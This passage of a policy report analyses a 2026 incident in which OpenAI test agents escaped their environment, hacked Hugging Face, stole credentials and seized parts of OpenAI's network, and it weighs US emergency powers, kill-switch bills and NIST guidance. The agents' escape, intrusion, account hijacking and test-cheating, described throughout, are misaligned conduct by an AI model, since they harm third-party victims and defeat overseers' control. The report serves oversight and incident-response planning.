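Hugging Face fixed the flaw the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen passwords and keys. These steps protected Hugging Face but did not stop the agents at OpenAI. On July 19, six days after the break-in ended, agents in further tests were taking control of parts of OpenAI's own network, which set off the alert that led OpenAI to discover what had happened.

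Once OpenAI knew which test was responsible, it blocked the test within a day and cut off much of the research environment's access to the internet. Shutting down the models took longer. By July 23, staff had reported that all work using the main model's family was shut down, but they later found one more version and stopped it on July 29. Even a developer with full control of its own computers may need several days to find every copy of a model.

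Before July 20, each company had part of the evidence. Hugging Face's investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server, and OpenAI had its agents' saved files. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in those files and called the company, which had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. The companies did not discover the connection during their July 17 contact because OpenAI was asking as a possible victim. A trusted intermediary with access to both companies' records might have found the connection sooner.

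Hugging Face also had trouble using AI to investigate the intrusion. Commercial models' safety filters blocked its requests to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Its staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to less restricted models after the two companies made contact. A national plan could arrange such access in advance, so that a victim doesn't have to apply for it during a break-in.

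The outside analysis published in August came from METR and Redwood Research, which both study risks from advanced AI. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to 13. That excluded the decision of June 27 and the slow discovery after July 13, which matter most for judging the response. OpenAI covers both periods in its own report and concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, but the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's account for both periods.

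### What the government knew and did

The FBI learned of the break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were behind it, according to Reuters' sources. *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days* (Moon, 2026) reports that Hugging Face itself had contacted the bureau. Hugging Face did not say when, but it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement by July 16, at least four days before OpenAI made the connection. The FBI declined to comment to Reuters, so it is unclear whether the bureau had begun to trace the intruder.

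CISA's part is even less clear. Neither Hugging Face's disclosure nor OpenAI's account of its initial response mentions CISA, a Cyber UCG or a government order to stop anything. OpenAI lists the outsiders it worked with, including its lawyers, the security firm CrowdStrike and the maker of the software service its agents had exploited, but names no federal agency. Federal officials may still have helped without either side announcing it.

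By July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, had received a briefing on the disclosure and was monitoring the situation, according to an official cited in CNA's *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers push kill switch*. By then OpenAI had blocked the test and was shutting down the models.

The government probably did not need a Cyber UCG for this incident. The agents reached a limited set of internal data and credentials, and Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with the public models and datasets that users download. The intrusion was serious for the company but probably fell short of PPD-41's test of demonstrable harm to national interests. Tampering might have met that test, because altered files could have spread to thousands of other organizations. On July 16, the intruder was still unidentified,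 and officials could not have been sure which kind of incident they had.

Officials put most of their pressure on OpenAI after containment was well under way, and they were seeking information. In a July 31 letter published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked for a briefing and expressed concern that OpenAI had failed to detect and stop its agents in real time. In early August, 15 state attorneys general wrote to ask for more details. On August 24, Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, according to Otto (2026), in *OpenAI*. The subpoena was the firmest step in these weeks, and it came from a state more than a month after the break-in.

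### How the incident fits PPD-41's roles

PPD-41 names a leader for each part of the response to a cyber incident but gives no role to the company that caused the incident. In the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion, that company did the part of the response nobody else could do.

| Work | Who leads under PPD-41 | Who visibly did it in July |
|---|---|---|
| Finding whoever is behind the intrusion | FBI | OpenAI and Hugging Face, by comparing evidence |
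| Technical help for the victim | CISA | Hugging Face's staff and outside specialists |
| Intelligence support | Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Not publicly known |
| Keeping the victim's business running | The victim | Hugging Face |
| Stopping the system that caused the incident | Nobody | OpenAI |

The table reflects what the companies have made public, so it may leave out federal help. The last row would still be empty under PPD-41, because the directive treats whoever is behind an intrusion as someone to investigate and disrupt. In this case, that party was a well-known American company that could switch the intruder off.

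Threat response usually aims at an arrest, an indictment or sanctions, but none of these had an obvious target here because no criminal or foreign state was involved. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement. Withdrawing it would have left the FBI with a cooperative victim but no suspect, and would not have settled whether anyone had broken the law.

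The FBI could still have helped identify the source. Until July 20, Hugging Face could not rule out that a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service was running the agents. Investigators who could get records quickly from cloud companies might have identified OpenAI as the source before then. This work doesn't depend on the intruder having a motive, so threat response has some value in an AI incident even when there is nobody to prosecute.

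### The originating developer problem

The developer whose AI causes an incident is often the party best able to stop it and with the most to lose from admitting it. Only OpenAI could end the test, cut off the agents' network access and restrict access to the model. Chris Krebs, CISA's director during Trump's first term, advised companies to ask whether they could spot an AI in their network and shut it down fast, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). Hugging Face could spot the agents and block their access to its systems, but it could not stop them from running.

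OpenAI also held most of the evidence about why the agents acted as they did, and it decided what outside reviewers would study. It had strong commercial reasons to downplay the incident. Reuters reported that its executives were preparing for a possible public offering. According to Axios, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington in the week after the disclosure to push for the quick release of the company's latest model.

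OpenAI behaved better than those incentives might suggest. It announced its responsibility a day after making the connection and published further findings on July 28 (OpenAI, 2026). Its technical report includes embarrassing facts, such as the advice on June 27 to let the test continue. Hugging Face's chief executive thanked the company for its collaboration. But Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in publicly and had evidence that pointed to OpenAI, so OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet for long. The case therefore offers little evidence about how a developer would behave if the victim had noticed nothing.

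OpenAI's own procedures did not specify who should decide in such a case. The company reported that the agents' behavior did not fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident. It is now setting out which behaviors staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may pause a test, isolate systems or approve a restart. Otto reports that OpenAI also plans to alert staff within 30 minutes of a problem and to pause the work automatically if nobody resolves it. These changes address the failure of June 27 and would also help the government, since an official who calls a developer at night needs to reach someone with permission to stop the model.

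PPD-41 also defers to affected entities on warning other victims, which works poorly here because the developer whose AI caused the incident may be the only company that knows who those victims are. On July 28, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also used accounts on four other services during the incident, and said it would keep notifying the services' owners directly. That was right, but the owners depended on OpenAI to search its own records thoroughly and tell them what it found.

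A federal power to halt models would not have solved this problem by itself. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, news reports described the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let Homeland Security intervene when a model takes a risky action its developer did not intend. Officials would not have known which company to order to stop before July 20, and OpenAI was already stopping the test by then. The power would matter more if a developer refused to act, or if its agents were still attacking other companies after officials identified the developer.

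Reviewing models before release would probably also have missed this intrusion. Senator Mark Warner had proposed that developers submit their most powerful models to the NSA for testing before public release. But an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the intrusion. The incident happened during testing, so federal oversight that covers only finished products would start too late.

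### Late disclosure in other cases

The delay before the public learns of an AI incident consists of the time the developer takes to notice what its system did and the time it then takes to tell someone. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI took seven days after the break-in ended to notice and one more day to tell someone. A legal deadline of 72 hours from discovery would therefore not have sped up disclosure.

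Earlier activity by OpenAI's agents took much longer to become public. In September, an independent researcher in Germany, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found evidence that the agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and used them to probe the site as early as May 13. *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes him as saying that catching this in May "could've prevented the later incident". OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the May 13 event. It had mentioned that an agent used an exposed Hugging Face credential on that date, but the researchers said the probing went beyond what OpenAI had described. They found no evidence that the probing led to a break-in.

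Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August 2026, according to a *New York Times* report cited by MeriTalk (2026). A senior official discussed the case publicly on October 17, about five months after the earliest submission. The applications put nobody's safety at risk, and an incomplete form looks much like a human applicant's mistake. Such incidents are therefore hard for the affected organization to notice, and most cyber reporting begins with that organization.

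The visa case had a federal victim, so officials had a direct interest in a prompt warning. Hugging Face had good security staff and its own AI tools, and it detected the agents within days. A small company, a school district or an understaffed government office might not have noticed them. A reporting rule would help such victims only if developers also had to monitor their agents well enough to find out what the agents had done.

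### The White House Accord

The administration's first broad response to the summer's incidents was a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump signed it on September 29 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", meaning no court can enforce them as a contract.

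Trump had already rejected a stronger approach in May, when he scrapped a planned executive order that would have put AI models through an extended government review. His AI adviser, David Sacks, had urged him to drop it. Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles were unhappy with the decision. Bessent feared that AI-led attacks could severely disrupt the banking system. The executive order Trump signed in June made such reviews voluntary.

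The administration defends the Accord by arguing that companies understand their own models best and can correct them without slowing American progress. Trump told reporters that the models are "very complex" and that companies "understand that they have to self-police", according to CNN (2026). The July incident partly supports this argument. Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it stopped the test within hours, probably faster than officials could have drafted an order and checked its legal basis.

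It also shows the limits of the argument, because OpenAI's internal controls had raised an alarm two weeks before the break-in, but its staff let the test continue. An outside auditor might have found that weakness during a routine review and insisted on a clearer rule. But an auditor who visits periodically cannot respond to an incident over a weekend. A company is also least likely to keep a moral commitment when doing so would mean giving up an important product.

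### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, Trump announced the leaders and duties of a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Associated Press' *Trump Names National Intelligence Director Jay Clayton to Lead Federal AI Task* (2026) and CNN name three other senior members:

- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, who is vice chair
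- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal hiring

The Force reports to Trump and Wiles. It coordinates the administration's AI strategy and its dealings with AI companies, infrastructure providers, consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations. It has 120 days to recommend how to oversee AI, so its deadline is about February 1, 2027.

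The Force's membership suits a policy review better than an emergency response. Under PPD-41, the FBI and CISA do most of the practical work in a cyber incident, but neither agency's head is among the Force's four leaders. Clayton's office leads only intelligence support. The Force resembles the White House committee that handles cyber policy more than the temporary group that manages an incident day to day. Its announcement lists no contact for a company to call if another developer's agents break into its systems.

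### Proposals for compulsory reporting

Clayton has made incident reporting a central priority for the Force. In a television interview on October 17, he said that "the American people want to know the government is the cop on the beat". He also said that developers are responsible when their products hack into websites. MeriTalk reports that the Force is considering mandatory reporting for developers. The reporting process should be fast and complete enough for companies and agencies to identify harm and coordinate their response.

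Clayton used the visa applications as his example. He said officials had "immediately told Anthropic" to help the organizations affected, patch their systems and prevent a repeat. In the remarks MeriTalk quoted, he cited no law requiring Anthropic to comply, although this sounds like an order. A large developer would normally comply to stay on good terms with the government. A smaller or foreign one might not, and officials would then need a legal power to back up the request.

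At the Force's November 12 meeting, Michael described progress on the national reporting standards for developers, according to an administration spokesperson cited by CNA. The group also discussed ways to encourage reports from infrastructure companies. "Standards" and "encourage" are softer terms than "mandatory", so the Force may not have decided whether to require reporting.

A useful reporting rule would have to cover events like the one on June 27, when OpenAI's agents were breaking the rules of a test but had not yet attacked Hugging Face. Such a rule would be hard to write because models often cheat on tests, a problem that OpenAI considers common in all the most advanced language models. If companies had to report every instance, the few serious ones would be hard to find. The rule could start from the severity levels that OpenAI is developing for its own staff and require a report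 when, for example, agents get past a security barrier or coordinate without permission. An agency would still need to check how companies applied the levels, since each company has an interest in rating its own incidents low.

The rule should also require the developer to warn the victim directly. Hugging Face needed OpenAI's evidence more urgently than any agency did, and an agency that received a report would have had to find the right person at Hugging Face and pass the report on. Clayton told Anthropic to assist the affected organizations, which is similar, but he did so after the event.

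### Whether a task force is enough

The Force has the same legal weakness as PPD-41. The president set it up without new legislation, so it gives the government no new power over private companies. Requiring all AI developers to report incidents would therefore normally take a statute, or a rule that some agency already has the power to make.

On October 14, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration to go beyond voluntary commitments and adopt mandatory federal safety standards and independent testing, according to Johnson (2026), in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*. They wanted agencies to test models more rigorously for security threats, including the ability to escape a test environment. Two days later, agencies led by CISA and the NSA published detailed guidance on securing those environments.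 The guidance is voluntary, according to Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*.

Supporters of the administration's approach can answer that the Force does not need powers of its own, because its members run agencies that already have some. Ferguson's commission, for example, can act against companies that deceive consumers, and might treat breaking a public promise about safety as deception. PPD-41 also works by coordinating existing powers, which let the government act quickly after SolarWinds. The comparison is weaker for AI developers, because no federal agency has the general job of supervising them, while a Cyber UCG brings together agencies whose main jobs include investigating hackers and protecting networks.

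The Commerce Department's AI testing center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is the closest thing to a specialist body. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. A closer link could get technical advice to the president's staff faster during an incident. But the White House also wants rapid AI development, and companies and the public would have reason to doubt a safety finding if political staff could influence it before publication.

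## Federal powers that could stop an AI system

No body in the federal cyber response system can order a private AI developer to stop a model. CISA's directives bind only federal civilian agencies, and companies join Gold Eagle voluntarily. Such an order would need authority from another law. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models. Several older emergency powers might also work, although Congress wrote none of them for AI. Two bills before the House would create a new power.

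### The export-control order to Anthropic

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company immediately needed a license to export or transfer its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any country, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobeying, according to a Bloomberg report based on a copy of the letter and carried by Business Standard as *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

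The order applied to people inside the United States under the "deemed exports" rule. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign citizen counts as exporting it to that person's country, even if the person works in California. The ban therefore covered Anthropic's foreign employees, as the company explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic switched off both models for all customers that night and left its other models running.

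Lutnick cited laws that let the government control civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. The main one is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, whose regulations let Commerce impose a license requirement on one company by letter, without declaring an emergency or publishing a rule. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

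Lutnick gave no reason for the restriction in his letter. The public explanation, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, came from Anthropic. The company said that officials had described the method to it only verbally, and that the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to play down the problem, but the government has not offered a competing account.

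Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials the following Monday. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and customers regained access on July 1. Zafar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that Commerce never explained the controls.

The episode shows that the government can get a model off the market in an evening. But the order restricted who could use the models, so Anthropic could still train and run them with American staff. If an agent built on Mythos 5 had been running out of control in Anthropic's network, the order would not have required anyone to stop it. It could have made containment harder by locking foreign engineers out of the system they were trying to fix.

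The legal basis is also uncertain. Commerce advised companies in 2009 that providing computing services over a network was not in itself an export. A chatbot customer receives answers, while the model's weights stay on the developer's servers. Anthropic complied, so no court had to decide whether such access counts as an export. A challenge would have been difficult anyway, because the 2018 Act exempts Commerce's decisions from the statute that companies normally use to contest agency action.

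### The request to OpenAI and the review of new models

Also in June, the government asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, but it did not issue such an order. OpenAI could lawfully have refused, though refusing would have been risky in the month when Commerce took a rival's best models off the market.

The administration's standing arrangement for new models is voluntary too. The text of Executive Order 14409 in the Federal Register sets out these steps:

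1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber work.
2. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model.
4. The developer and the government may choose those partners together.

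An earlier draft of the executive order allowed 90 days for the review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that officials finished the detailed testing framework in August, but the White House had still not released it by September 10.

Most of the leading developers had already agreed to let the Commerce Department's AI testing center examine models before release. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that the center had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased systems. Neither those agreements nor the executive order lets the government keep a model off the market if it fails a test. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight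 And Cybersecurity*, a legal analysis, argues that participation may be nearly compulsory in practice, because a developer that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. That pressure could work well on a large American company planning a launch, but it would have much less effect on a developer that had already decided to defy the government. The order's tests also concern cyber capabilities, so a model could pass them and still be good at designing pathogens.

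Of these measures, only the letter to Anthropic legally bound a company.

### Older emergency powers and a runaway system

A harder case than Anthropic's would be an AI agent that has escaped from an American developer's test and is breaking into American companies. The agent runs on servers in Virginia and Texas, and no foreign government is involved. The developer believes the reports are wrong and refuses to shut the agent down. The president's lawyers would probably consider three statutes and a lawsuit.

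The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is the basis for most American sanctions. The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from outside the country. He can then block or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. He could sign the declaration and the order on the same day. The act would be difficult to use here because the threat comes from Virginia and Texas. Lawyers might point to the developer's foreign investors or customers, but those would only establish a foreign interest in the property.

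The same Act also exempts personal communications and the exchange of "informational materials". In 2020, two federal judges relied on the second exemption when they blocked President Trump's restrictions on TikTok. A developer could make a similar argument about a chatbot's answers, although it would be much weaker for an agent that steals passwords. The Act would fit well if a foreign state had stolen the model and was running it abroad, but American orders would be least likely to be obeyed there.

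The president can use the Defense Production Act of 1950 when he finds that an action is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense, which the Act defines to include protecting critical infrastructure. The Act does not require a foreign threat. He can allocate materials, services and facilities, and make companies put government contracts first. The Commerce Department's regulations under the Act let it direct a company to stop using a facility for one purpose and use it for another, so the department could conceivably order a cloud company to take computing power away from the AI agent.

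Presidents have already delegated much of this authority to cabinet departments, which could issue an order within a day or two if their lawyers agreed. The lawyers might well object, because Congress passed the Act to get things produced and delivered during the Korean War, and a judge could see an order to switch off a model as an attempt to regulate a dangerous product. The president must also find that a material is scarce and essential to defense before controlling its general distribution in the civilian market. President Biden used the Act on AI developers in 2023, but only to make them report on their largest models, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The criminal penalty for willful disobedience is up to a $10,000 fine, a year in prison or both. Only the prison term is likely to worry an executive at a large AI company. Most of the Act expires unless Congress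 keeps renewing it.

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 is the law people usually mean by a presidential "kill switch" for the internet. It lets the president close a communications facility or have the government take it over, with compensation for the owner. He must first issue a proclamation, which could take minutes. He can use these powers over radio after proclaiming a public peril, a disaster or another national emergency, but wires, which carry nearly all traffic in and out of a data center, require a proclamation of "a state or threat of war involving the United States".

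A runaway agent from an American company is very hard to describe as a threat of war. It is also unclear whether a data center is a facility for wire communication or a customer of one. Even if the courts accepted the order, closing network links would cut off every hospital and bank that used them, while the agent would keep running in the data center. President Roosevelt used the section in the Second World War, but no president has used it to close any part of the internet.

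A court injunction is the most promising of the four. The government or a victim sues the developer and asks a federal judge for a temporary restraining order. The judge can grant one within hours, without hearing the other side if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. The order normally lasts up to 14 days. Before granting a longer injunction, the judge must weigh the strength of the case, the likely harm to each side and the public interest. The injunction can bind the developer, its staff, and anyone who knows of the order and actively helps them break it. A company that disobeys is in contempt of court and can face fines that grow every day.

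The Justice Department set a useful precedent in 2011 when it sued the unknown operators of Coreflood, a program that had infected a large number of computers to steal banking details. A judge in Connecticut let the government replace the servers that controlled the program and send infected machines in the United States a command to stop running it. The case rested on laws against fraud and illegal interception, both of which Coreflood's operators were clearly breaking.

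The developer of a runaway agent might not be breaking any federal law unless it knew what the agent was doing. A company whose servers the agent had entered could still sue under state law for negligence or trespass. If no statute applied, the government could cite *In re Debs*, an 1895 case in which the Supreme Court upheld an injunction against railroad strikers because they were obstructing interstate commerce and the mail, but modern judges might hesitate to rely on it. A judge would also need evidence that the agent was dangerous and that this developer was running it, and the developer might hold most of that evidence on the first night of the emergency.

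Sector regulators can give orders only to the firms they oversee. A banking regulator, for example, could make a bank disconnect an AI agent but could not make the developer stop the agent.

A president could also claim inherent constitutional power to act without a statute, but that claim would probably fail in court under the Supreme Court's 1952 steel seizure decision, Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer.

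### The bills before Congress

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026. Lieu wanted the government to have "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models", according to his office's *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*. The bill would give this power to the Homeland Security secretary, acting through the director of CISA, the main cyber agency, which would gain the authority over companies that it now lacks.

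The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to stop their models, cut off users and suspend individual accounts. If an incident occurred, the secretary could order a proportionate response after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, tell users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed the order. CISA would check compliance through an audit or inspection.

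The other bill, the FRONTIER Act, was introduced by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It covers AI oversight more broadly and would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment, and the developer would have a chance to fix the problem if time allowed. A final order would require written findings.

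| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Homeland Security secretary | Commerce Secretary |
| Trigger | An incident that has already occurred, such as loss of control, or unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million in damage | An imminent risk that a model will contribute to 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage |
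| Models in development or internal use | Probably not, unless the company also offers the model to others | Yes |
| How long the order lasts | No limit in the bill | 45 days if provisional, 90 if final, with renewal only on new findings |
| Challenge | Petition to the secretary within 48 hours, or review by a federal appeals court | Expedited hearing, then a federal court |
| Maximum civil penalty for defying an order | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day |

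Neither bill would clearly have covered the July intrusion that prompted Lieu and Moran to act. The Kill Switch Act excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were in an internal test with an unreleased model, as Broadband Breakfast points out. A lawyer could argue that the red-teaming exclusion does not apply because the bill's definition requires a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But "other structured testing" has no such condition, and the bill is aimed at models that companies offer to others. The FRONTIER Act would cover internal tests, but the harm at Hugging Face fell far below its threshold.

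The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) better addresses another practical problem, that several companies may be running the same model. An emergency order under the Act would bind the developer's affiliates and anyone who knew of the order and joined in the forbidden activity, which could include a cloud company. The order would also normally cover modified versions of the model, so a developer could not escape it by slightly retraining and renaming the model.

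The summary describes the emergency orders as the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. If Commerce refused to issue one, the president would not be able to use the Defense Production Act on those grounds instead. This might not prevent another letter like Lutnick's, since Commerce could cite concerns about foreign intelligence.

Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in October. It would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, and it uses roughly the same threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. Anthropic would be subject to the law it drafted, which is a reason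 to examine the threshold closely. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have also drafted a bill on catastrophic risks from AI.

Both House bills were still in committee in late November. They will die when this Congress ends on January 3 unless both chambers pass them first. Lieu wants his bill passed before then. If it isn't, he could well reintroduce it, since he joins the House Democratic leadership in January. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors also have to settle a dispute over state laws such as SB 53 and RAISE, which the bill as introduced would override. Trahan proposed in November to keep stricter state laws, but had not yet published new text.

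### The dispute over a standing halt power

Supporters of a halt power can point out that existing laws fit poorly. In an emergency, officials would have to choose among a trade law, a sanctions law, a Korean War production law and a wartime telegraph law, then persuade a developer's lawyers that it applied. A statute written for this purpose would settle that argument in advance and give companies notice to prepare a way to shut down every copy of a model quickly. Anthropic supports a legal power to block unsafe releases and repeated that position in its statement objecting to the June order.

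The dispute with Anthropic is also the best reason to worry about abuse. In March, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk after it refused to relax its limits on autonomous weapons. A federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian". Three months after the designation, Commerce restricted Anthropic's two best models without giving a reason. No public evidence connects the two decisions, but an administration that wanted to punish a developer could have written the same letter, and neither Congress nor the public could have told the difference. The written findings in the FRONTIER Act would make it easier to tell. The Kill Switch Act requires only a report to Congress, with no deadline.

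Officials could also make an honest mistake. If Anthropic's account is right, the government took a product away from hundreds of millions of people over a weakness that other models shared. Under the Kill Switch Act, an appeal would not suspend the order. The secretary would have five days to answer, and a failure to answer would count as a refusal. A company could go to the appeals court sooner, but it might still lose a week's business to an order that nobody independent had reviewed.

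Suddenly shutting down an AI model can hurt people who have nothing to do with the incident. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the problem of keeping businesses running when a model becomes unavailable. After the June order, National Law Review advised companies to search their internal tools, sales platforms and software for hidden connections to the two models. A hospital can't do that search during an outage, and security teams might lose the model they were using to find the intruder. The Kill Switch Act would require officials writing the rules to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, as well as gentler steps such as slowing a model down or moving its work to an earlier version. Those steps would be useful only if customers had a working backup.

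The worries about abuse and error are serious, but they matter more for how Congress writes the power than for whether it should exist. The June order had no explanation or end date and was in effect for more than two weeks without a judge reviewing it, so a statute could hardly offer less protection. The most sensible design is probably an order that takes effect at once, expires within a few days unless a judge extends it, and begins with the narrowest step that would contain the system. Judges already grant temporary restraining orders on short notice and incomplete evidence, so early review need not cause much delay. Officials would still have to give the judge technical evidence that did not come solely from the developer.

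## Published plans and exercises for an AI emergency

The power to halt an AI system is useful only if officials know that something is wrong, which system is responsible and what to do once it stops. NIST has started to write guidance on these steps for individual organizations, and independent researchers have proposed plans for whole governments. RAND, an American research institute, has run exercises with officials to see what they would want to do in imaginary AI crises. This work has not yet produced a national plan that names who would lead the response to an AI emergency.

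### NIST's November 2026 report

In November 2026, NIST published Internal Report 8621 on the findings of its May workshop. Participants found gaps at every stage of the usual response cycle.

The first gap is in detection. Security teams normally monitor networks, devices and user accounts. If an AI agent obeys a command hidden in a document, it may send files to a stranger through its own valid account, and the monitoring records will look normal. According to ExecutiveGov, participants wanted "reasoning-layer telemetry", roughly a record of how the agent understood its task and why it took each step.

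Since cutting off one machine may not be enough, participants suggested containing an agent through its permissions. A company would cancel every password and access token the agent holds, wherever the agent is running. The company could do that in minutes only if it already kept a list of these credentials, so participants also asked for better management of agents' accounts.

Investigators may not be able to reproduce an incident, which makes the original prompts, outputs and records of the agent's actions much more valuable. In a hospital, these could include patients' medical details. MeriTalk reports that participants saw a conflict between preserving such records for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them.

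Responsibility is also unclear when several vendors are involved. A company may buy an agent from a reseller, which gets the model from a developer, which runs it on a cloud provider's servers. Any of them might hold the logs or be the only one able to fix the fault. Participants wanted contracts to specify who must report an incident, who must keep evidence and who may inspect it. Contracts could bind these companies much sooner than a new law. But contracts would not help a third party whose servers the agent broke into, because the third party has no contract with any of these companies.

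Robert Saul, who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, argued that every phase of the response cycle needs rethinking when the target is a model or an agent, according to an abstract published by NIST (2026). Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, also considers existing frameworks inadequate for AI. It warns that an organization that can't tell how far an incident has spread may shut down far more than necessary.

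### The planned update and the October practices

NIST plans to revise SP 800-61, its incident response manual, to address AI incidents. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems. A possible Part B would cover harm from an AI system's misuse, malfunction or other unintended action. Raunak and Cihon called the first kind of incident "AI as the object" and the second "AI as the subject". They suggested that guidance on the second kind might concentrate on national security and public safety, which would leave out most chatbot errors.

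The division could be awkward in practice. In July, OpenAI had a problem with its own agents' behavior while Hugging Face had an intruder, so the two companies would have used different parts of the manual for the same incident. Neither part would specify who leads when several organizations are involved, and the current manual doesn't either. NIST's road map sets no deadlines for either part.

The road map also includes a separate set of voluntary principles for highly capable agents that go beyond their intended task during training or testing. This description closely matches the ten practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published on October 16, so those may already be the planned principles. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes several steps that ordinary cyber guidance lacks:

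- Before restarting an agent, the developer should check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did.
- Staff should have other AI models check the facts, from outside the family of the model that misbehaved, along with human reviewers.
- Recovery during training should not accidentally reward the bad behavior or teach the model to hide it.
- Developers should notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, including companies it only passed through on the way to its target.

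Under the practices, developers should also report near misses, which the agencies define as events that posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. After making any reports the law requires, developers should send this information to NIST's AI center and the NSA. Neither body leads any part of the response under PPD-41, so one of them would have to pass an urgent report on to CISA or the FBI.

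The chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga complained in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices are written for developers, while affected companies are usually neither training nor testing an agent. He counted roughly 30 cases that four developers disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one breach. He has a commercial interest because Mitiga sells security services, and the practices do tell developers to notify victims. But he is right that they contain little guidance for a hospital with an unknown agent in its network.

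A law firm writing in National Law Review expects the voluntary practices to become a benchmark for whether a developer behaved reasonably. Plaintiffs might therefore cite them in lawsuits against developers that ignored them. The threat of a lawsuit could improve preparation, but the lawsuit would come too late to compel anyone during the incident.

### Proposals for a national response

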